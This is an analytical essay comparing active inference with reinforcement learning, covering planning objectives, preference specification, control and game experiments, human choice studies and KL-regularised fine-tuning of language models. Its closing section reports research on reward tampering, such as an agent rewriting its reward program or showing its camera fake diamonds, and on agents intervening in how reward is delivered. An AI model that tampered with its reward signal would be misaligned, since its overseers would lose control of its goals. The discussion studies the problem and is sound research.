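Separating the predicted and preferred distributions is not enough if planning can change the prediction to match the preference, as happened with the agent that assumed it would be rich and "inferred" a winning lottery ticket.

Let p(s′ | a) be the model's probability of the next state s′ after action a, and let q(s′ | a) be the belief that the agent uses in planning. If the preference scale is 1, the free energy of the action, apart from a constant, is

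F(a) = KL(q(s′ | a) ‖ p(s′ | a)) − E_q[r(s′)]

When q is free to vary, the agent can lower F by shifting probability towards rewarding states, as long as the extra reward outweighs the divergence from the model. At the best q, this gives

F(a) = −log E_p[e^(r(s′))]

Suppose the agent can choose between a sure reward of 3 and a gamble with a 10% chance of a reward of 10 and a 90% chance of nothing. The table gives −F, so higher values are better.

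| Belief about the next state | Planned chance of winning the gamble | Value of the gamble | Value of the sure reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to vary | 0.9996 | 7.698 | 3 |
| Fixed at the model | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |

With a free belief, the agent gambles and plans as if a win were almost certain. Distorting the odds adds only about 2.3 nats of divergence but nearly 10 units of imagined reward. The agent ranks actions by the average of e^r, and because e^r rises so steeply with r, it is extremely risk-seeking in the economist's sense.

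In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, Nuijten and de Vries (2026) prevent this by requiring the transition belief to match the model, so that q(s′ | a) equals p(s′ | a). The divergence is then zero, and the agent compares expected rewards of 3 and 1. They justify the restriction by noting that random transitions belong to the environment, and that an agent cannot control them or infer them by planning. In earlier work, Nuijten and colleagues left beliefs about future states free and relied on Lázaro-Gredilla's correction instead.

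The newer method also fixes the agent's beliefs about the present state and the parameters of its model while it plans, leaving only the choice of actions free. Otherwise, an agent in the four-cell maze could decide to go left and conclude, because it wants food, that the food must be there. Fixing the transitions removes this optimism, but the agent still seeks information because Nuijten and de Vries keep the terms that reward learning about the model.

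In the discussion beneath *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes says that a good solution to wishful thinking keeps desires and beliefs apart and updates them in different ways. He accuses supporters of the free energy principle of doing the opposite. Nuijten and de Vries do keep them apart in their agent, where experience changes the model and preferences affect only the choice of actions.

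### Where preferences come from

Natural selection supplies many of an animal's preferences. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples, which help determine what an animal finds surprising. Van de Cruys and colleagues add habits, which gain precision through repetition, and goals that people adopt from parents and peers. They say these sources have no fixed hierarchy, so a learned goal can override hunger, as it does in a hunger striker.

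An artificial agent can also learn its preferences. *Active inference: demystified and compared* describes agents that come to prefer the outcomes they find they can achieve. Such an agent needs no reward signal, but it may settle into behaviour that its designer would consider a failure. According to the paper, this behaviour might even minimise reward in reinforcement learning terms. When a machine has a particular job, its designer normally has to specify its preferences.

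*Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Filippo Torresan, Ryota Kanai and Manuel Baltieri, December 2025) tests how the way a designer specifies an agent's preferences affects its behaviour. Each agent started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right. It could see where it was but had to learn what its actions did. It considered all 256 sequences of four moves, of which six reach the goal.

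The researchers varied the preferences in two ways. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one cell, while a soft one spreads it according to distance from that cell. A shaped preference has a different target at each step, which marks out a route, while an unshaped one has the same final target throughout. Ten agents of each kind ran for 200 episodes:

| Preferences | Performance |
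|---|---|
| Hard and shaped | All ten agents reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards |
| Soft and shaped | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after the main learning phase |
| Soft and unshaped | A sharp drop at around episode 50, then a recovery to at least 60% success in most episodes |
| Hard and unshaped | A smaller drop and a similar recovery, but slightly fewer successes overall |

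The agents without shaping made more mistakes but discovered all six routes and learned more about the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this knowledge might help the agents if something blocked a route, but did not test this.

The mistakes arose partly because the risk term can favour plans whose results the agent does not know. Suppose a hard, unshaped preference gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight cells 0.01. The agent knows one route that reaches the goal on the fourth move and another that never does. It has no idea where a third plan leads, so at every step it considers all nine cells equally likely. Adding up the four steps gives these totals:

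| Plan | Risk | Expected log-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Known route to the goal | 13.90 | −13.90 |
| Known route that misses the goal | 18.42 | −18.42 |
| Unfamiliar plan | 7.62 | −16.41 |

A reward maximiser whose rewards equalled these log-preferences would take the known route to the goal. An agent that minimises risk prefers the unfamiliar plan, because the entropy of its uncertain prediction lowers that plan's risk. Shaping removes this problem by making the next cell on the known route the target at each step, which reduces that route's risk to 0.33.

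Torresan and colleagues describe this attraction to unfamiliar plans as an implicit drive to explore, since trying such a plan teaches the agent where it leads. The attraction did less damage because the agents also scored plans by variational free energy, which penalised unfamiliar ones, and chose the move with the most support across all the plans instead of following the single most probable plan.

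The soft and hard preferences in the experiment correspond closely to dense and sparse rewards in reinforcement learning, and the shaped preferences to reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for intermediate progress. Writing a goal as a probability distribution therefore doesn't solve the problem of specifying it. A designer who can't decide what reward a robot should get for cleaning half a room will find it no easier to decide how probable a half-clean room should be, and must also make all the probabilities add up to 1. The most successful agents on the grid had preferences that already specified a route, cell by cell. In a larger environment, the designer may not know a route, and the agent then has to find one from the final goal alone.

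## What experiments with machines and people show

An agent that knows only its final goal has to explore before it can plan a route there. In November 2026, Nuijten and de Vries tested whether expected free energy helps with this. Their agent starts with no data, learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. They ran the agent on four standard control problems, with and without the terms for information gain, and compared it with established reinforcement learning methods.

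### Four control problems

In each problem a machine starts at rest at its lowest point and has to move back and forth to gain energy. The agent must hold a pendulum upright, drive a car out of a valley, raise the tip of a two-jointed arm (the acrobot) above a line, or swing up a pole on a moving cart. The reward is sparse. It stays at about −6.9 except near the goal, where it rises to 0, so the agent usually can't use it to work out which way to go.

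The agent's model consists of neural networks with a Bayesian last layer, so it keeps a probability distribution over the weights in that layer instead of a single value for each. This gives a simple formula for information gain. At every step, the agent improves a 40-step plan by gradient descent and takes the plan's first action. It learns no policy or value function. Its preference distribution is proportional to e to the power of the reward, which corresponds to a preference scale of 1.

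The rivals were PETS, which plans with five neural networks that predict what will happen next; PETS with a bonus for going where the five networks disagree; MBPO, which trains a policy partly on short simulated runs; and SAC, which trains a policy on real experience alone. All received the same reward, and the researchers tuned the weight of the PETS bonus separately for each problem. Every method had ten episodes of 300 to 500 steps, with ten random seeds. The table gives the average percentage of steps that each one spent at the goal in its tenth episode:

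| Problem | Full agent | Without information terms | PETS | PETS with tuned bonus | MBPO | SAC | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 23 | 0 | 3 |
| Mountain car | 38 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 21 | 0 | 32 |
| Acrobot | 21 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Cart-pole | 89 | 89 | 42 | 42 | 30 | 8 | 5 |

The full agent did far better than the other agents on the pendulum, but on the mountain car it barely beat random actions. The researchers let each episode continue after the car reached the goal, and a car that passes the hilltop stays at the edge of the track unless it drives back. Time at the goal is therefore a poor measure of control in this problem.

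Nuijten and de Vries had planned to count successful runs instead, but changed the measure after the experiment because random actions usually met the acrobot criterion. The full agent succeeded in all ten runs of every problem by the original count. With ten more seeds, it had 20 successes on the mountain car to 10 for PETS with the bonus, and 20 to 18 on the acrobot. The acrobot difference could easily be due to chance.

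### What the information terms contributed

The two versions of the agent share a model and a planner, so any difference between them comes from the objective. Without the information terms, the agent never reached the goal in its tenth episode on three of the four problems. When the goal is more than 40 steps away, every plan this agent can simulate has the same expected reward, so gradient descent cannot improve the plan and the agent stays near its starting point. By the tenth episode on the acrobot, it had visited 0.2% of the cells in a grid of possible states, compared with 17% for the full agent.

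On the cart-pole, random actions swing the light pole through the upright position in half of all episodes, so an agent finds the goal without searching for it. Both versions of the new agent reached 89%. PETS also maximises expected reward with a learned model, but it reached only 42%. The gap must come from the model, the planner or the training schedule. PETS was run with smaller networks than its designers used, to match the new agent's, and it retrained after each episode, while the new agent retrained every 100 steps. The same differences affect the comparisons with PETS on the other problems, so those results make the objective's contribution look larger than it was.

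The researchers also tried a dense reward, which rises steadily towards the goal, on the pendulum and the cart-pole. With this reward, the agent without information terms succeeded in all 20 runs and the full agent in 19. The information terms therefore helped only when the reward gave no guidance and the agent was unlikely to find the goal by accident.

The version without them is also not the best possible reward maximiser. It holds its beliefs about the model fixed while it plans, so it can't account for the chance that a trip to an unfamiliar region might reveal a way to the goal. In Wei's terms, it is closer to a naive planner than to a Bayes-optimal one. The experiment shows that an information term can help such a planner when exact planning over beliefs is infeasible.

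Nuijten and de Vries stress that the scale of the preference acts as an exploration weight. They varied this weight, 1/λ, on three of the problems, with six seeds each. Every run succeeded for values from 0.1 to 1. At 10, only four of six pendulum runs and two of six cart-pole runs succeeded, because some agents kept exploring instead of holding the goal.

One setting thus worked for all four problems, whereas the best weight for the PETS bonus ranged from 0 on the cart-pole to 10 on the pendulum. The researchers call this comparison indirect because the two agents also differ in other ways. The shape of the reward probably helped too. Far from the goal, all plans have the same expected reward, so even a small information term decides between them. Near the goal, a difference of about 7 nats in preference outweighs the information terms, which were about 0.03 nats per step by the tenth episode.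 A task with many small rewards along the way would be a harder test of a single scale.

The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept and say it does not show a method that scales. They gave the agent the reward function, so it did not have to learn its preferences. They expect the right scale to change on larger problems, because information gain grows with the number of dimensions in the model and the preference does not. The agent also counts the information in an unfamiliar region once for every step it plans to spend there, although a second visit would teach it much less than the first. Because it retrains only every 100 steps, an observation that contradicts its model may not affect its plans until much later. No method succeeded in any of six runs on a cart-pole with walls beside the cart, where the agent's smooth model could not represent the collisions.

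### Learning games from few examples

*AXIOM* (Heins et al., 2025) describes an active inference agent that learns simple video games from pixels. Its model represents the world as objects that mostly move in straight or simply curved paths and occasionally affect one another. One part of the model groups pixels into objects, a second sorts the objects into types, a third learns kinds of motion such as falling or bouncing, and a fourth learns how interactions change the motion and the reward. The model adds components when it encounters something new, and every 500 frames it merges redundant ones, which lets it generalise. For instance, after a few missed balls it can learn that the player loses points when a ball hits the bottom of the screen, wherever it lands.

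The researchers built ten games and gave each agent 10,000 steps, with ten seeds per game. They compared AXIOM with BBF, a model-free method known for learning from little data, and DreamerV3, which learns a world model with neural networks. AXIOM scored far higher on several games. In Hunt, it earned 206 points, against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. The paper describes AXIOM's rewards as higher or on par in every game, but in Cross and Drive its average was lower than those of both other methods.

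The researchers also ran versions of AXIOM with one part changed. Adding up the average scores over the ten games gives a rough picture of what mattered:

| Agent | Total over ten games |
|---|---|
| AXIOM | 712 |
| AXIOM without information gain | 849 |
| AXIOM without merging | 371 |
| AXIOM with a hand-tuned distance for interactions | 935 |
| BBF | 15 |
| DreamerV3 | 21 |

Removing information gain raised the average score in eight of the ten games, although many of the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds. Heins and colleagues explain that the term sometimes drew the agent to informative states that lowered its score. The term helped on Bounce, where the score was 27 with it and 8 without. Without the term, AXIOM picks the plan with the best predicted reward, and it still beats both rivals by a wide margin.

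AXIOM's advantage therefore comes mainly from its world model. Merging components roughly doubled its total, and specifying how close two objects must be to interact raised it again. The games suit these assumptions because each consists of plain coloured shapes that move smoothly and rarely interact. BBF and DreamerV3 start without such knowledge, and the researchers confirmed that both improve with more training on the games where they had looked no better than chance. AXIOM also plans by simulating many possible futures at each step, which BBF does not do. The version without information gain in the table is a reward maximiser with the same model and planner, and its total is higher than the full version's. The researchers acknowledge that they built in the assumptions about objects by hand and have not run AXIOM on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning.

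### Active inference without expected free energy

*Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent predicts the whole range of returns an action might bring, not only the average. Its method groups similar situations in an internal representation and learns the distribution of returns there. It doesn't need a model for simulating the future.

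They tested it on 19 simulated control tasks: seven with soft robots, seven with jointed bodies such as a running dog, and five in which the agent sees only camera images. One rival, DTD3, was their own method with just the active inference component removed. The others were existing methods, of which DSAC, another distributional method, came closest. The table gives average ranks by final return, where 1 is best:

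| Tasks | New method | DTD3 | DSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Jointed bodies | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Camera images | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

These problems are larger than AXIOM's games, and the comparison with DTD3 isolates the new component. But that component is not expected free energy. In their derivation, Akgül and colleagues make an agent's preference for a sequence of states proportional to e to the power of that sequence's return, so the expected log-preference is just the expected return. The objective has no separate term for information gain. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that the method explores because it tracks its uncertainty about returns. They left out a bonus for varied actions that appears in their derivation, because adding random noise to the actions worked better.

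The gain seems to come from how the agent represents its situation. In another test, the agent moved through a two-dimensional grid in which only one hidden dimension mattered for reward. The new method kept finding the reward as the grid grew, while a standard distributional method and a model-based one failed. When there was no simpler structure to discover, all three performed about equally well on large grids. Grouping similar situations is also an old idea in reinforcement learning, so the result is better evidence for a technique inspired by active inference than for the objective.

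### From small problems to the largest systems

Earlier comparisons of the two approaches used much smaller problems. In 2021 Dimitrije Marković and colleagues tested active inference on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. It did better than two established algorithms when the best option changed occasionally, but it did not learn efficiently when the payoffs stayed fixed. The result for fixed payoffs is consistent with the later proof by Kandemir and Çelikok that information gain shrinks too fast to correct for early bad luck. Also in 2021, Sajid and colleagues compared active inference with two reinforcement learning agents on a nine-cell version of Frozen Lake. These tests helped clarify how the agents behave, but they could not show whether active inference would work when an agent has to learn its whole model. The 2026 experiment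 on control problems tested this.

The strongest AI systems at the end of 2026 are far larger than anything in these experiments. They are mostly built on large language models, which developers first train to predict text and then improve with reinforcement learning. The first stage minimises surprise, since the training loss is the average negative log-probability of the next piece of text. It resembles perception in active inference but doesn't involve scoring plans. The second stage maximises a reward, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

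Expected free energy appears to have no results at that scale. Akgül and colleagues, who are sympathetic to active inference, write that it "has not delivered major practical gains in state-of-the-art RL". In their view, researchers who tried to apply it have largely rederived familiar exploration bonuses. Reward therefore has a record of success in large systems that expected free energy lacks. This is only weak evidence that expected free energy would fail in a large system, because nobody seems to have tried it with comparable resources.

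### Paying for information

Active inference is also a theory of how people and animals behave. This is a separate claim, because a machine can benefit from an information bonus even if no brain uses one. Researchers test the theory on people by fitting several models to their recorded choices and seeing which fits best. The result depends heavily on which competing models the researchers include.

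In *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, Zhang and colleagues had 25 people play a game for apples, which they later exchanged for money. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). In each of 120 rounds, a player chose between a left path that always gave 6 apples and a right path that gave anything from 0 to 12. The right path gave an average of 9.6 apples in a good context and 2.4 in a bad one, and the context changed at random from round to round. In some rounds, the player could first pay a ranger one apple to reveal the context.

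Most players paid the ranger when they could, which the researchers take as a sign of an inclination to explore. If the contexts are equally likely, a reward maximiser who knew the odds would also pay every time. Either path gives 6 apples on average to a player who doesn't ask. A player who asks can take the right path in the good context and the left path in the bad one, which gives an average of (9.6 + 6) / 2 = 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying the ranger.

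The researchers compared three models using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that credits a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable parameter. The active inference model scored best, although it had five adjustable parameters. The others were a model-free reinforcement learning model, which learns the average payoff of each option and had two parameters, and a model-based one, which had three.

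The model-based rival used the same kind of beliefs about the payoffs as the active inference model and updated them in the same way. It also took into account that the ranger's answer would allow a better choice of path. But nothing in it favoured trying the right path just to learn its odds. Players often took that path early on, even in the bad context, and later switched to the left. An exploration bonus would explain this, and so would planning for reward over the whole game, because what a player learns in the first few rounds can increase the reward from the remaining hundred or so.

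The active inference model was also more flexible than the theory requires. In expected free energy, a single preference scale sets the weight of reward relative to every kind of information. Zhang and colleagues fitted separate weights for reward, information about the context and information about the payoffs. Depending on these weights, the model can behave like a pure reward seeker, a pure explorer or anything in between. A good fit therefore shows that players valued information about the payoffs in some way, but not that they traded it against reward as the theory predicts.

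The reviews published with an earlier version, *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk in Human Decision-Making*, raised several of these problems. At first the researchers compared active inference only with the model-free rival and did not penalise extra parameters. One reviewer asked for a much more extensive comparison and wrote that the central claim "remains unvalidated". In response, the researchers added the model-based rival and the penalty. They also generated artificial choices from each model and checked that the model that had generated the choices fitted them best. They conceded that one could design a better reinforcement learning model with a similar exploration strategy, but did not test one.

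Another reviewer asked why a plan that begins by consulting the ranger does not specify how to use the answer. The researchers replied that a policy in active inference is a sequence of actions. Their model thus has the same limitation as the simulated agents in the T-maze, whose plans could not depend on what they would learn from a cue. When the researchers gave weight only to reward, their simulated agent refused to pay for the ranger's help, although paying would have earned it more. The weight on information about the context has to compensate for this limitation. A high fitted weight could therefore mean that people enjoy knowing the context, or just that they plan to use the information.

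### Brain activity

The researchers also used EEG to look for brain activity that rose and fell with quantities in the fitted active inference model. Expected free energy correlated with activity in the frontal pole, at the front of the brain, while players decided whether to ask the ranger, and with activity in the middle frontal gyrus, behind the frontal pole, while they chose a path. These correlations were stronger than those for the reward term alone, and the researchers suggest that expected free energy better represents the value the brain uses to guide actions.

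The researchers did not test any competing model of the brain data, and the reviewers objected. A reinforcement learning model with an exploration bonus also adds reward to a measure of information, so its values might follow the same activity just as closely. One reviewer pointed out that simpler factors could also explain the activity. For example, it differed between the first and second halves of the game, and players knew more about the payoffs in the second half but might also have been less alert.

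The researchers examined many brain regions and moments, so some correlations were likely to arise by chance. They did not initially correct for this, but the final version of the paper does, and only some of the correlations remain statistically significant. The journal *eLife* rated the evidence as solid for the modest conclusion that people choose and learn "in a manner consistent with the essential ingredients of active inference". Many versions of reinforcement learning also have those ingredients.

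### Variety and curiosity

An agent that minimises risk in the active inference sense is attracted to varied outcomes, and this prediction sets the two accounts further apart. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues tested it in an earlier experiment, reported in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015), using a task with two options. They found that surprise minimisation explained people's choices better than utility maximisation, and concluded that people try to keep their options open.

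This is better evidence against a simple reward maximiser than the ranger game, because the prediction does not depend on the use of information. But boredom with repetition could also explain the result, and a reward that depends on earlier outcomes can represent boredom. The results of the ranger game are also less clear. When players did not know the context, both paths had the same average payoff and the right path's payoffs varied far more, yet players chose the two about equally often. They showed neither an attraction to variety nor an aversion to it, unless opposite tastes in different players cancelled out.

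In *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2019) studied curiosity by simulating agents rather than testing people. A simulated rat chose between one arm of a maze with a small, certain reward and another with a large, uncertain one. When the rat had to learn the odds in the uncertain arm, valuing information about them made it try that arm early and then settle on the better arm. When the odds changed at random and a cue revealed them, valuing information about the current context worked better.

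These simulations compared the full agent with versions that lacked one or both information terms, some of which also chose more randomly. None of these versions planned to use the cue. Suppose the small reward is worth 2, the large one 4 and an empty arm −2, as in the first simulation, and the uncertain arm gives the large reward 75% of the time in a good context and 25% in a bad one. The uncertain arm is then worth 2.5 in the good context and −0.5 in the bad one. Consulting the cue and then choosing is worth (2.5 + 2) / 2 = 2.25, against 2 for always taking the certain reward. A reward maximiser that planned both steps would therefore consult the cue if doing so carried no penalty, but the agent without the information term kept choosing the certain reward.

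The study also reviews experiments in which animals seek information they cannot use. An animal chooses between two options, one of which includes a signal that reveals the coming reward during a delay. The signal changes neither the reward nor the wait. Pigeons on average preferred an option worth two pellets with such a signal to one worth three pellets without it. Researchers have found similar preferences in starlings, rats, monkeys and people. These results are some of the best evidence that animals value information apart from its use, since an agent that cares only about the number of pellets should take the three. A rival explanation is that looking forward to a reward is itself pleasant, and the signal makes that pleasure start earlier.

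One of these experiments does not fit the simplest version of active inference. Monkeys preferred the option with the signal more strongly when more water was at stake. The information term in expected free energy is separate from the reward, so the preference should be the same whether both options offer a little water or a lot. Schwartenbeck and colleagues matched the data only by assuming that the agent's choices become less random as the reward increases. If the signal is worth 0.693 nats, an agent that multiplies its scores by 0.5 before choosing takes the informative option 59% of the time. Multiplying them by 2 makes its choices less random, and it takes that option 80% of the time. The assumption is plausible, but the researchers added it after seeing the monkeys' choices, so these data do not test it.

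### What a fair comparison would need

These studies of choice have usually compared active inference with reinforcement learning models that had no beliefs, could not plan to use an observation, or explored only by chance. Yet reinforcement learning has long had methods that add a bonus for uncertainty, such as upper confidence bounds, and earlier experiments suggest that people mix this kind of directed exploration with random choice. A fair comparison would give the reinforcement learning model the same beliefs as the active inference model, the same ability to adapt later choices to what it observes, and an uncertainty bonus with an adjustable weight.

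If that bonus were information gain, the two models could become identical, because Wei's version of expected free energy is reward plus weighted information gain. In that case, choice data could not distinguish them. Researchers would learn more by comparing kinds of bonus. Information gain shrinks faster with experience than a typical confidence bound, so exploration should fade at different speeds under the two bonuses.

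Changing the price in the ranger game could also separate curiosity from planning. The answer is worth 1.8 apples to someone who knows the odds and uses it well. At a price of 2 apples, such a person should stop asking if they care only about apples. Someone who also values the 0.693 nats of information for their own sake should keep asking, as long as λ is below about 3.5 per apple. If the researchers then multiplied every payoff and the price by ten, asking would lose 2 apples on average instead of 0.2, and the same person should stop unless λ is below about 0.35. Making choices less random at higher stakes would not change this prediction, because it strengthens whichever preference the person already has. Researchers could fit each model to the rounds at the original price and test which one predicts players' choices at the new prices.

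## Designing learning systems under each account

An engineer building an agent must decide what to specify, whichever account describes people better. A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward function, and a model-free agent can learn the rest from experience. An active inference agent needs a prediction model, which it can learn from data, and a preference distribution, which the designer usually has to supply.

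Da Costa and colleagues count this as an advantage for safety. They argue that a user can encode an agent's goals explicitly in its world model, and that any difference in behaviour between two agents will appear as a difference between their models. The claim holds for small, hand-written models. In the four-cell maze, an engineer who asks why the agent visited the lamp room can look up its belief about the food, the reliability of the lamp and the agent's preferences. But a reward planner in the same maze has an equally readable belief and reward function. Both agents are explainable because they plan with a model people can read, which a model-free network lacks.

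Learned neural networks remove much of this advantage. Suppose a cleaning robot's network compresses each camera image into 32 numbers. The designer cannot list every image of a tidy room, and doesn't know which combinations of the 32 numbers represent one. The designer can give the network example images to encode, but the goal then covers whatever the network treats as similar to them. The designer can still split a plan's score into risk and ambiguity, but may not know which features of the room the risk depends on.

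Da Costa and colleagues suggest deep networks as a promising way to build richer models. Da Costa and a different group of colleagues, including Gavenčiak, are more cautious in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024). They warn that using neural networks to represent complicated dynamics would probably make a model harder to interpret. They prefer to assemble models from simple parts, and cite AXIOM as evidence that this can work. AXIOM's objects and rules are easier to inspect than a network's weights, but its designers built in assumptions that suit simple games.

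### Fine-tuning a language model

Developers of language models already use a free-energy objective, although they usually call the method reinforcement learning. They start with a trained model π₀, which gives each possible answer x a probability, and assign each answer a reward r(x). The reward may come from an automatic check or from a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. They then look for a new model π that maximises

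E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β is the price of each nat of departure from the original model. To find the best π, one can write out the divergence and collect the terms:

objective = −β E_π[log π(x) − log(π₀(x)e^(r(x)/β))]

The product π₀(x)e^(r(x)/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to 1. Dividing it by their sum, Z, gives a distribution π\*, and the objective becomes

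objective = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. The best model is therefore

π\*(x) = π₀(x)e^(r(x)/β) / Z

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result this way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) instead derives it with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to 1.

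Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. A is wrong and has a reward of 0, while B and C are both correct. The best model then depends on β and on the exact rewards:

| Setting | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| β = 1, B and C both worth 1 | 0.356 | 0.483 | 0.161 |
| β = 0.1, B and C both worth 1 | 0.000 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| β = 0.1, B worth 1 and C worth 1.1 | 0.000 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
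| β = 0.01, B worth 1 and C worth 1.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

In the second row, the best model scores 0.523 on the objective. Keeping the original model would score 0.4, and a model that always answers B would score 1 − 1.204 = −0.204 because it is so far from the original.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the original model as a prior and e^(r(x)/β) as the evidence that the reward provides about each answer. Only the ratios of this evidence between answers matter, so with β at 1 we can suppose that a judge would approve A with probability 0.368 and B or C with certainty. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each answer given approval, shown in the second row of the table. Fine-tuning is variational inference on this account, because the negative of its objective, divided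 by β, is the variational free energy of this probabilistic model. The lowest possible value of that free energy is −log Z.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty is essential, because without it the best model puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every answer. They also point to generative distributional control, which minimises a different divergence and gets comparable results, but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning, and mention active inference among the frameworks that treat an agent as a generative model.

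A defender of reward maximisation can include the penalty in the reward, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. The new reward is r(x) + β(log π₀(x) − log π(x)), which changes as the model π changes, like the rewards in a convex MDP.

The objective is only the risk term of expected free energy, with π\* as the preference distribution. It has no term for ambiguity or information gain. Its success supports representing goals as distributions, but is not evidence for building in curiosity.

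The Bayesian account describes the best possible model, which training may not reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. Korbak and colleagues grant that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β. It also does not explain why, in one set of experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the original model.

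### Matching a distribution instead of maximising

Even with the penalty, fine-tuning can leave a model giving nearly the same answer every time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the target. If two answers are equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 0.1, a commonly used β of 0.001 makes the better one more than 10^43 times as likely in the best model. If two answers have equal rewards, their relative probabilities never change, so a correct but unusual answer remains less likely than an equally rewarded common one. In the table, B stays three times as likely as C when both are worth 1.

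GX-Chen and colleagues correct this by raising the rewards of good answers that the original model rarely gives. With β at 0.1, adding 0.1 × log 3 = 0.11 to the reward of C makes B and C equally likely. A designer can therefore choose the spread of answers by adjusting the reward, as long as the penalty remains.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as a shift from maximising rewards to matching the reward distribution. The method trains the model towards a target proportional to π₀(x)e^(βr(x)), which has the same form as π\*. Here β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the β above. On six mathematics benchmarks, a model with 32 billion parameters averaged 48.4% after FlowRL training, compared with 38.3% after GRPO and 43.3% after PPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

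Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that one part of FlowRL was unnecessary. FlowRL trains a small extra network to estimate log Z, but replacing its output with random noise left accuracy slightly higher, at 36.2% instead of 35.6%. Liu and colleagues instead estimate log Z from the answers the model has just generated. The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks, as a percentage:

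| Model size (parameters) | Before training | GRPO | FlowRL | GFlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 23.0 | 32.5 | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| 30 billion | 74.5 | 75.8 | did not converge | 78.3 |
| 235 billion | 81.3 | 82.4 | did not converge | 83.4 |

GFlowRL's advantage over GRPO falls from 8.4 points to about 1 in the largest model, which had less room to improve. That model received only 30 training steps with GFlowRL, compared with 100 with GRPO. A different 7-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 1646 on Codeforces programming problems after GFlowRL training, compared with 1314 after GRPO. Another language model rated the variety of solutions to the mathematics problems from 1 to 5, giving GFlowRL 3.93, FlowRL 2.64 and GRPO 1.21.

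It is less clear that matching the distribution caused these gains. Without a limit on how strongly unusual answers can affect each update, GFlowRL's accuracy on the smallest model fell from 40.9% to 37.0%, removing almost half of its advantage over GRPO. Both methods also divide an answer's log-probability by its length. If every answer has 1,000 tokens (units of text), the distribution that brings the loss to zero weights the reward 1,000 times as heavily as the stated target does. That distribution is far more concentrated than the target, so the variety probably depends partly on training stopping well before the model reaches it.

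Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, object that FlowRL still minimises KL(π ‖ π\*), which barely penalises a model for ignoring some of the good answers. They add a term meant to approximate the reverse order, KL(π\* ‖ π), which penalises this severely. On difficult optimisation problems, their method scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, against 40.1% for GRPO.

GX-Chen and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that the direction of the KL divergence matters less than people think, since both directions give zero when the model matches the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) helps reconcile the two positions by considering the case where the model cannot represent the target exactly. Minimising KL(π ‖ π\*) can then make the model concentrate on a few reliably correct answers.

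Strengthening the penalty does not always help, because it also preserves the original model's mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a penalty with β = 0.3 to a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. The penalty preserved more variety on two tasks. On the first, the small model found a correct solution within eight attempts 82.5% of the time with the penalty and 79.7% with rehearsal. On the second, a mathematical task, the success rate was only 20.7% with the penalty, against 81.6% with rehearsal.

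### Tampering with the goal signal

Any agent that acts on a signal about its goal might do better by interfering with the signal. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish interference with the program that computes the reward from interference with the information the program receives. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its observed reward. For example, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed the button that activated it and forgot to eat and sleep.

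Everitt and colleagues use a grid in which an agent earns 1 for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. Suppose the agent can either deliver two diamonds or rewrite the program that computes its reward so that it always outputs 100. An agent that plans to maximise the reward it will observe rewrites the program. An agent that evaluates future outcomes with its current reward function does not, because rewriting the program delivers no diamonds and so scores 0. This second agent has no reason to change the program, but it might still show the program's camera a picture of diamonds. Everitt and colleagues argue that combining suitable design principles can remove both incentives, however capable the agent is.

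*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that must learn its goal. If people send it a large reward when they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. Every reward it has received fits both explanations.

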